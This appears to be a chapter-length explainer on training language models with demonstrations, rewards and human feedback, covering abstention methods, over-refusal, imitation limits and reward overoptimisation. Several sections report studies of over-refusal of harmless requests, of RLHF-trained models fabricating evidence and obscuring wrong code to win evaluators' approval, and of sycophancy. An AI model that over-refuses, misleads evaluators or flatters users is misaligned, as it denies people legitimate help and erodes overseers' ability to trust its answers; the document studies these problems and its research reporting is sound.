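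Even when labels are made for the right model, it can learn the wrong rule from them. It is meant to learn to decline when it lacks the answer, but it can also fit the labels by learning which kinds of question usually get a refusal. An and Xu tested this by training models on ParaRel and asking them questions from other datasets. R-Tuning reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 49% to 41% on ParaRel, but from 68% to 26% on TriviaQA and from 65% to 15% on school science questions. The model seems to have learned a rule for abstaining that worked on ParaRel but was far too cautious on the other datasets.

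### A reward with three outcomes

Reinforcement learning doesn't need fixed labels. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with another language model to judge correctness. It compared a binary reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, with a ternary reward, which gives 0 instead of −1 for abstaining.

Suppose GRPO draws four samples, and one is "I don't know", two are right and one is wrong. The average ternary reward, which serves as the baseline, is 0.25, so abstaining scores below average and becomes less likely. If one is right and two are wrong, the average is −0.25 and abstaining becomes more likely. Under the binary reward, "I don't know" gets the same −1 as a wrong answer, so it can never score above average.

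Wei and colleagues trained models on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. These are the average results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent, when it had to answer from memory. The share of questions it declined is what remains after subtracting the right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
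| None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | −38.7 |
| Supervised, true answers | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 | −57.4 |
| Supervised, "I don't know" labels (R-Tuning) | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 | −1.5 |
| Supervised, the model's own reasoning | 23.8 | 48.4 | 27.8 | −24.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | −42.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, ternary reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 5.7 |

In their version of R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues labelled a question "I don't know" only if the model got it wrong in all 256 attempts. Even with this very lenient rule, the model lost more than half of its correct answers. The ternary reward produced almost twice as many correct answers as R-Tuning, with only slightly more errors. On these averages, R-Tuning would be better only if the penalty for an error were more than about 5.5 points.

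The ternary reward also made the model decline about two thirds of the questions, and the share it answered correctly was 10 points lower than with the binary reward. Whether that is too cautious again depends on the penalty for an error, but the binary reward does better only if that penalty is less than about 0.17 points.

The gap between methods narrows when the model has documents to consult. There, R-Tuning made Llama 3.1 8B decline only 11% of questions and slightly raised its accuracy, from 37.7% to 40.1%. The ternary reward raised accuracy to 44.4% and reduced wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8%. On CRAG alone, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%.

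R-Tuning made the model most cautious on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems unrelated to the training data. The model solved 83% of the problems before R-Tuning and declined 91% afterwards. However, supervised training on true answers also reduced accuracy, to 16%, without causing any refusals, probably because it taught the model to answer without working through the problem. R-Tuning may have damaged the same skill. If so, many of the refusals were justified, because the model could no longer solve those problems.

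After supervised fine-tuning on its own reasoning, which included "I don't know" for questions it couldn't answer, the model still solved 80% and declined 1%. So copying doesn't always make a model over-cautious, and much depends on the text it copies. With the ternary reward, the model solved 85% and declined 3%.

Wei and colleagues also tried combining the two approaches by giving +1 for abstaining on questions the model couldn't answer before training. This slightly lowered the average score, from 25.6 to 23.2 for Llama with documents. They attribute this to the labels becoming outdated as the model's knowledge changed during training.

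### Setting the reward for abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, while keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They used GRPO to train two small models on medical entrance exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The break-even column comes from the formula in the previous section, and the results are the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers.

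| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At −0.5, even a blind guess among four options scores as well on average as abstaining, so unsurprisingly neither model abstained. Granite's sudden change is also understandable, because it was right on slightly under half of the questions. A model with that accuracy that could barely predict which questions it would get right would do best to answer everything when the break-even was 0.375 and nothing when it was 0.5. Qwen was more accurate and changed gradually.

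With a reward of 0.3 for declining, Granite probably declined too often even by the reward's own standard. Declining everything earns 30 points per 100 questions, while the version trained with a reward of 0 would have earned 32.4 under the same scoring (15 − 6 + 0.3 × 78). With only about 100 test questions, that difference is well within the noise. But once every sample in a group is "I don't know", the rewards are all equal, so GRPO can't move the model back toward answering.

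On competition maths, Granite had the opposite problem. Before training, it said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of problems when given the choice. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight samples would contain a refusal, so there was almost never a refusal to score. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 66%, but the trained model never abstained.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by adding supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong and declined 39%. They describe this as a useful reduction in errors compared with the untrained model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, though, the model gave 31 fewer correct answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses almost 4 times as many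 points as a correct answer earns.

Replacing the random labels with R-Tuning gave worse results, with 21% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues blame the supervised stage, after which about 60% of the answers were "I don't know", and suggest reducing the share of "I don't know" examples to 20–30%. Too many of these examples may make the model decline too often in a way that reinforcement learning can't undo.

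Larger changes in the reward had milder effects in TruthRL. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, Llama 3.1 8B declined 15%, 24% and 34% of the CRAG questions. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 gives the best balance, but their evaluation also scores abstentions as 0, which favours the model trained with that reward. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would score 51.6 and the model trained with 0 would score 49.2.

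A faulty checker can change the price by accident. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a simple rule-based one, the model declined about 96% of the questions and got virtually none right. A plausible reason is that the rules rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. Suppose a checker recognises a share $v$ of correct answers. With +1 for an accepted answer, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for abstaining, a model that is right with probability $p$ gains by answering only when

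$$p > \frac{1}{2v}.$$

If the checker marks only 60% of correct answers as correct, the model must be 83% sure to answer. If it marks fewer than half as correct, the model should decline even when it is certain. Labelers who miss errors have the opposite effect and encourage guessing.

### Rewarding an honest "unsure"

In An and Xu's method, FiSCoRe, the model gives an answer and then adds "sure" or "unsure", with "unsure" counting as abstaining. The model answers each training question ten times, and a separate model groups answers with the same meaning. "Sure" earns a point if at least five of the ten answers agree with the one given, and "unsure" earns a point if fewer do. A correct answer earns an additional reward.

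Without the additional reward, the model labelled almost everything "unsure", because it could earn full marks by giving scattered wrong answers and marking each one that way.

After training on ParaRel, FiSCoRe kept far more of Llama 3 8B's knowledge on unfamiliar questions than R-Tuning did. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68% to 62% with FiSCoRe and to 26% with R-Tuning, and the combined F1 scores were 0.71 and 0.50. On ParaRel itself, R-Tuning had the better F1 score, 0.79 against 0.74. FiSCoRe also made the model somewhat over-cautious, with accuracy on Natural Questions falling from 37% to 22%.

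Agreement between a model's answers is also an imperfect sign of knowledge. A model that repeats the same misconception ten times and says "sure" still earns the confidence reward and misses only the additional reward for being correct.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can similarly make a model refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a set of such requests and found that several leading models of the time refused many of them. In one setup, Llama 2 dismissed questions about how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack as "not meaningful". The paper attributes the problem to "lexical overfitting", in which models react to particular words instead of the whole request. A model that learns to decline certain kinds of trivia question makes much the same mistake.

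Traditional refusal training teaches a model to either help or decline, based on the request. That works badly for dual-use requests, which can serve both good and bad purposes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, which scores the answer instead. The reward penalises unsafe content according to its severity and rewards helpfulness, including indirect help such as a safer alternative. The model can then explain the general idea and leave out instructions that would make harm easier.

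OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer than its earlier model o3 on dual-use prompts, made less severe mistakes and was much more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, but controlled experiments had similar results. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports that other researchers have made similar changes through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Scoring the answer gives the model more options than a flat refusal, but if the penalty for unsafe content is large enough compared with the reward for helping, the model will still score highest by saying very little.

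## The limit set by what labelers can write

A model that copied its labelers perfectly would give every possible answer with the same probability as they do. Its answers would be as good as theirs on average, by any measure of quality, and would contain the same mistakes equally often. If 8% of the labelers' answers contained a wrong date, 8% of the model's would too. More demonstrations from the same people can bring a model closer to this level but not past it. RLHF doesn't have this limit, because a labeler who can't write an excellent answer may still recognise one, but it is limited by how well labelers can judge answers.

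This suggests a simple test, which is to have someone compare the model's answers with the labelers' own. A perfect imitator should win about half the time. A model that wins clearly more often has become better than the people it learned from, at least in the judge's opinion.

### Summaries that beat the originals

Stiennon and colleagues ran this test in 2020. They fine-tuned models on about 117,000 Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. Labelers then compared the models' summaries with the writers' own. They preferred a large supervised model's summaries 43% of the time, so it did slightly worse than the people it imitated. They preferred summaries from a model a tenth of that size, trained with human feedback, 61% of the time, and those from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback about 70% of the time.

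Separate ratings on a seven-point scale showed the same pattern. The 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model got full marks for 20% of its summaries, close to the 23% for the human-written reference summaries, while the feedback-trained model of the same size got full marks for 45%. Its biggest gain over the supervised model was in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary includes.

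Some of this preference came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries than people did, and labelers tended to like longer ones. After a correction for length, labelers still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time.

The comparison was also a bit unfair to the Reddit users who wrote the original summaries. They were writing for other Reddit users, whereas the labelers judged how well a summary conveyed the post to someone who would read nothing else. Part of the gain may come from the model learning what the researchers meant by a good summary. In a fairer test, the labelers would have spent as long writing demonstrations as they did comparing summaries, which was thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues found this too expensive, so their results don't show whether comparing is a better use of a labeler's time than writing.

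The standard dataset of news summaries is an example of poor demonstrations. Its summaries are the "highlights" that news sites print with their articles. Labelers gave these an average of 5.54 out of 7, and gave the articles' first three sentences 6.23. The opening sentences were about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after a correction for length.

The researchers read the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which labelers preferred the article's first three sentences to the highlights by at least three points. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because their writers assumed the reader had seen the headline. In 10, the highlights included information that wasn't in the article. A model that imitated the highlights perfectly would have both faults, and would do worse than a program that copies the first three sentences.

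The InstructGPT results that Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 are less direct evidence. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When the models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points), or 71% (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples. Labelers who hadn't worked on the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model hadn't just learned the tastes of the labelers who produced that data.

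But GPT-3 had never been trained on demonstrations, so these figures measure the combined effect of all the fine-tuning. InstructGPT also beat the supervised baseline 73% of the time, which is a more relevant comparison. That still doesn't show that InstructGPT beat the labelers, because the baseline may write worse than the people it copied.

The choice of demonstrations also mattered a lot. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, the resulting models won only 27% and 30% of comparisons with the same baseline.

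### Choosing the best of sixteen

A made-up example shows how good the judging has to be. Suppose a model's answers have an average quality of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the labelers' answers average 55. Perfectly imitating the labelers would raise the model's average to 55. Now suppose that the model instead writes 16 answers to each prompt and a judge picks one.

If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 16 answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect judge therefore gets 50 + 17.7, or about 68. For an imperfect judge, the gain shrinks in proportion to the correlation $\rho$ between judged and true quality:

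$$\text{average quality of the chosen answer} = 50 + 10 \times 1.77 \times \rho.$$

| Correlation | How often the judge picks the better of two answers | Best of 2 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.6 | 67.7 | 73.4 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 52.8 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 51.4 | 54.4 | 55.9 |

If a judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.25 with actual quality, the answer rated best of 16 will score about 54, which is worse than what the labelers would have written themselves. The break-even correlation is 0.28, which isn't very demanding, since a judge at that level picks the better of two answers only 59% of the time. Stiennon's labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. That would correspond to a correlation of about 0.75 if the researchers were always right, but they can't have been, since they often disagreed with each other.

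The starting point also matters. If copying had already brought this model to 55 with the same spread, any judge better than chance would take it past the labelers. Even the judge with a correlation of 0.25 would bring it to 59.

A developer can also train the model on the chosen answers and repeat the process. If the model learned to imitate a perfect judge's choices exactly, it would average 68. Picking the best of 16 new answers would then be the same as picking the best of 256 from the original model, and would average about 78. The second round would add about 11 points, compared with 18 in the first, because the chosen answers vary less than the original ones.

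Picking the best of several answers differs from RLHF, which changes the model's probabilities. Stiennon and colleagues compared the two and found that, at the same average reward, labelers thought the summaries were about equally good. The KL divergences differed more. Picking the best of $N$ answers moves a model's output by $\ln N - (N-1)/N$ nats, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 4.5 for 256. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model had moved 14 nats by the end of PPO.

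The table holds each judge's correlation constant, however many answers there are to choose from. With a learned reward model, the correlation usually falls as the number of answers grows, because stronger selection for a high score increasingly favours answers that the reward model overrates.

### Why a reward model helps when it adds no information

The example shows why judgements can help a model outperform its demonstrators, but not why developers train a separate reward model, which DPO doesn't use. A reward model can't hold more information about the labelers' preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and no labeler sees the new answers it scores. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why training a reward model should help at all.

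Under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model to comparisons and then applying reinforcement learning provably gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the comparisons directly. The proof treats the log-probability a policy gives an answer as its score for that answer. It assumes that policies and reward models can represent exactly the same scores, and that training always finds the best fit. The reward model then learns the same scores as the directly fitted policy, and reinforcement learning turns those scores back into that policy.

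In practice, using a reward model to rank the model's own outputs does help. Swamy and colleagues fine-tuned open Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. They used the DPO loss throughout, so the methods differed only in their training pairs. The offline version learned from the human comparisons. For the online version, the supervised model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same human comparisons ranked them, and the model then learned to prefer the top-ranked summary to the bottom-ranked one.

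GPT-4o judged summaries of 600 test posts, and the online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher than the offline version's. The gap stayed roughly the same when the researchers used only a fraction of the comparisons. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with the offline version, without any new human data.

Their explanation is the generation–verification gap, which means that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. In their maze example, a reward model only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to choose the right turn at every point. With summaries, a reward model scores the finished text, but a policy has to choose each word before the rest is written. A network can therefore learn a good reward model from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn a good policy. This narrows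 the search in reinforcement learning to policies that do well under a fairly simple reward, excluding the many others that also fit the comparisons.

This relies on neural networks needing less data to learn simple rules than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to learn both. Swamy and colleagues cite a good deal of earlier work to support this claim but don't prove it.

They also tested several rival explanations:

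| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training pairs make a good policy easier to find | Nearly tripled the prompts for online training | Almost no further improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Used only summaries from one model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners | Online training still improved the offline model |
| Online training does better at keeping the policy near its starting point | Used the same penalty in both versions | The gap remained |
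| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar text | Compared a reward model with the scores that a policy implies | The reward model was better, but on familiar text too |

The last result supports the rival explanation up to a point. Reward models did pick better summaries from new batches, but they were also more accurate on comparisons like those in their training data. The reward models and the policy started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons, so neither of those accounts for the difference between them. The generation–verification gap does, because the policy had to learn to write good summaries, which is harder than learning to recognise them.

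A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that summaries are fairly easy to judge.

Swamy and colleagues also doubt that online training helps by teaching a model to recover from its mistakes, since a language model can't delete what it has written. That argument seems hasty, because a model can still correct itself in a later sentence. But their main point holds for this experiment, where the only feedback on the model's own summaries came from a reward model trained on the same comparisons.

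### When judging is as hard as writing

If this explanation is right, online training should stop helping when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such cases.

In the first, the model had to summarise each post in two words, which takes hardly any planning. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons and judged the results on 6,000 prompts. A round of online training raised the offline model's win rate by at most about one point.

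The second case replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human summary. To predict this score, a reward model would have to predict the human summary, and a policy that could do that could write the summary itself. Online training didn't improve the score. A second pass of offline training raised it slightly, so there was still room for improvement.

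The hypothesis predicts both results, which makes it more convincing than an explanation fitted afterwards. Still, two-word summaries may also leave less room for any method to stand out. All the experiments use a single task and fairly small models, mostly with GPT-4o as the judge. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against this hypothesis. It also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited comparisons and widen on tasks that need more planning, but they tested neither prediction.

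Their experiments compare two ways of learning from preferences, so they don't directly test the limit on demonstrations. That limit depends on what is easy for people, whereas the experiments are about what is easy for a network to learn. The two often coincide, as with the simulated backflip. They differ when a labeler has the time and skill to write a good answer, but a network would need an enormous number of examples to learn to do the same.

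People can also find an answer as hard to judge as to write. A labeler who has to decide whether *Solo* is the right name for a film about Han Solo must either know the answer or look it up, and could then have written it. On short factual questions like this, comparisons let the labeler contribute little more than demonstrations do, though they can still help by showing what the model knows. The advantage of comparisons should be much larger for a summary, an explanation or a story, which takes skill to write but only some care to read. Stiennon and colleagues similarly expected reward modelling to be most useful where good demonstrations take great skill or a lot of time.

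### How an imitator can pass the people it copies

The limit applies to a perfect imitator that samples answers in the same proportions as the people it copies, which real models don't have to do.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They prove that low-temperature sampling, which favours the moves to which a model already assigns the highest probability, can produce this effect.

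Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 60% of the time, and otherwise picks one of four bad moves, each 10% of the time. A perfect imitator also finds the best move 60% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2} = 0.9.$$

At a temperature of zero, the model always plays the best move, although it was trained only on players who miss it 40% of the time. This works because their mistakes are scattered. If 60% of the players made the same mistake, the model would repeat it every time at a temperature of zero.

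Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this kind of improvement "skill denoising" and add two more, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". They studied all three with simulated experts, each with their own areas of knowledge, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped a model surpass its sources. Skill selection needs no special sampling. If doctors write the medical demonstrations and lawyers the legal ones, even a perfect imitator will answer a wider range of questions well than any one of them could. The limit is therefore what the best available writer can do on each kind of question.

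On news summaries, one model scored higher than the text it was trained to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues also tested T5, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the highlights. Labelers gave its summaries 5.92 and the highlights 5.54, at almost the same length. T5's summaries copied much more of their wording from the article, which may have kept out the unsupported details that spoiled some of the highlights. The researchers' own supervised model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored 5.40.

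Stiennon and colleagues sampled all their models at a temperature of zero because it worked best, but the supervised models' summaries of Reddit posts still lost to those the posters wrote themselves. The most probable wording of a summary isn't necessarily the best, because good summaries can be worded in many ways, whereas a chess position often has one best move on which good players tend to agree.

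Developers can also raise the limit by discarding weak demonstrations. Suppose the labelers' answers, which average 55, have a standard deviation of 10. If four labelers answer each prompt and a perfect judge keeps the best answer, the remaining demonstrations average about 65, and so would a perfect imitator's answers. Even a crude filter can help. Stiennon and colleagues trained their supervised models only on summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Their reward model later scored the excluded summaries more than half a point lower on average, which reduces the predicted odds that a labeler would prefer them by a factor of about 1.6.

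Filtered training text can come from the model itself. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), researchers had a model revise its summaries using people's written comments, then fine-tuned on the best of several revisions. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human ones 51% of the time (±5 points), compared with 44% after fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries. With only 100 written comments, the method matched human writers but didn't surpass them.

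Filtering depends on judgement, so it is consistent with the claim that judgement can help a model outperform its demonstrators. Like rejection sampling, it shows that judgement can do this without reinforcement learning.

Demonstrations can also come from a stronger model, as most of Tülu 3's did. The limit is then what the stronger model can write, which may be much better than what a labeler can, although the student may learn to make claims without having the facts to support them. The stronger model must still have surpassed human writing in some way, perhaps through reinforcement learning, which also trained the model that produced the Sokoban demonstrations.

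## The limit set by what labelers can judge

RLHF makes a model more likely to write answers that labelers approve of. The answers get better when labelers can tell good answers from bad ones, and otherwise only look better. Both usually happen in the same training run, because labelers catch some errors and miss others.

### How errors become harder to spot

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, 40% contain an obvious error and 10% contain a convincing one. Labelers approve 90% of the correct answers, 20% of the obvious errors and 70% of the convincing ones. The developer trains the model to copy the approved answers, then repeats the process with new answers.

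| | Correct | Obvious error | Convincing error | Approved overall | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 40% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| After one round | 75% | 13% | 12% | 78% | 43% |
| After two rounds | 86% | 3% | 10% | 86% | 58% |

The model becomes much more accurate, but the share of its errors that are convincing rises from a fifth to three quarters. A labeler who looks at a wrong answer is now almost twice as likely to approve it, because training has removed the errors labelers notice. The labelers are as careful as before, and the model need not intend to deceive them.

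The outcome is worse on questions that are too hard for the model, because the model produces few correct answers for RLHF to reinforce. A more persuasive wrong answer may then be the easiest way to get labelers' approval.

### How often labelers agree

Labelers often disagree about which answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 73% of the time, and that a separate group who produced none of it agreed about 77% of the time. In the summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with researchers between about 65% and about 85% of the time. Agreement was lowest when the least proficient labelers compared two summaries from the same policy, a kind of comparison that RLHF relies on heavily.

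Disagreement between labelers is a smaller problem if they make different mistakes. Suppose each labeler picks the better answer with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two labelers then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so if they agree 72% of the time, each is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three would be right about 92% of the time, and would agree with an equally accurate researcher about 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that pooling three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to this prediction. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons can average out much of the error that labelers make independently.

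Averaging labelers' judgements can't remove a mistake they all make. If no labeler notices that an answer wrongly dates the moon landing to 1959, they may agree perfectly, and the reward model will learn their mistake. A final evaluation by the same labelers won't expose it either. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 that this kind of evaluation shows only that a model fits the labelers' judgements. They also warned that training encourages models to exploit quirks in the labeling process.

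### More approval without more accuracy

To measure the effect of shared mistakes, researchers need tasks with known answers that people find hard to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In the first, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge the program, and they could run it and write their own tests.

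The starting models had learned by behaviour cloning, from human answers and arguments for the question task and from correct programs for the programming task. The researchers then trained them with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

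| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

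After RLHF, the models were better at defending wrong answers. They had made up evidence before RLHF too, but it was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the evidence was more plausible and the arguments more consistent. Incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote.

Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Evaluators spent about as long on the RLHF models' answers as on the earlier ones, or slightly longer. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, depending on the experiment, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

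The time limit was severe, since most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues point out that much real feedback comes from users who spend even less time, perhaps a minute. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the programming reward was a weak automatic test, not a model of human preferences, though the test correlated more strongly with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49). The results show what can happen when people judge in a hurry, but not how often it happens in commercial chatbots.

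### Agreeing with the user

People can also misjudge an answer because it agrees with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as praising bad work or dropping a correct answer when a user objects. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found such behaviour in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

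To find out whether human preferences encourage this, the researchers used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's views. They used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. The preferences also rewarded truthfulness, which conflicts with agreement when the user is wrong.

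Sharma and colleagues tested this conflict with 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. The test was tough because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive replies, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

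Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. But some kinds of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2. Sycophancy was present before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open checkpoints, from base models through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to the released versions. Base models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every model with further training gave in. When the objection named a different answer, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. RLHF is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of sycophancy.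 Demonstrations can also teach a model to give in, especially if they came from an assistant that already did.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it because of sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), OpenAI said that it had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. These ratings came from users rather than paid labelers, yet many users disliked the result of optimising for their own ratings. Replies that are pleasant to read once can become tiresome or harmful with repetition.

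Researchers know less about how people experience sycophancy than about how often models show it. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research and found that it doesn't evaluate how people perceive sycophancy. Some of what researchers count as sycophancy may seem to users like ordinary politeness.

### Optimising the reward model too far

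A reward model predicts people's judgements imperfectly, so it adds its own errors to the labelers' mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as training optimizes a policy further against a reward model's score.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labelers, because buying enough human judgements would have been too expensive. The study treated this model's scores as the true reward. It used the model's judgements to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the true reward rose at first and later fell.

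Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy to the optimised one. The true reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. They depend on things such as the size of the reward model, and a larger $\beta$ means that over-optimisation does more harm. The reinforcement learning formula isn't reliable very close to $d = 0$.

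The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, picking the best of $n$ answers works best at a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. The gain would disappear at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning has no such practical barrier, since each update starts from the last and can take the policy further from its starting point. It also needs more divergence for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

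Gao and colleagues give two reasons for the gap between the score and the true reward. The first is random error. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise that varies just as much, about half of any gain in the score is real. Random error slows progress but can't make quality fall. Quality falls only if the reward model is wrong about unfamiliar text, which is the second reason. For example, the model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length when the policy writes far too much.

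More comparisons and larger reward models both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The widely used KL penalty stopped the policy from drifting as far, but at a given divergence it didn't raise the true reward, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

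Fresh comparisons may help more. If a developer collects them and retrains the reward model in each of $k$ equal stages, the formula predicts an extra true reward of $\beta d \log k$. This assumes that the constants stay the same across stages and that the stages' distances can be added together, but the researchers tested neither assumption.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. A policy can therefore over-optimise human comparisons even without a separate reward model. Correcting the objective for answer length didn't solve the problem.

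Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. In a simplified model where answer quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain is at most roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term is there because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. Even a policy that knew the best of them could do no better than pick it, and the expected best of many random draws grows very slowly. By this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

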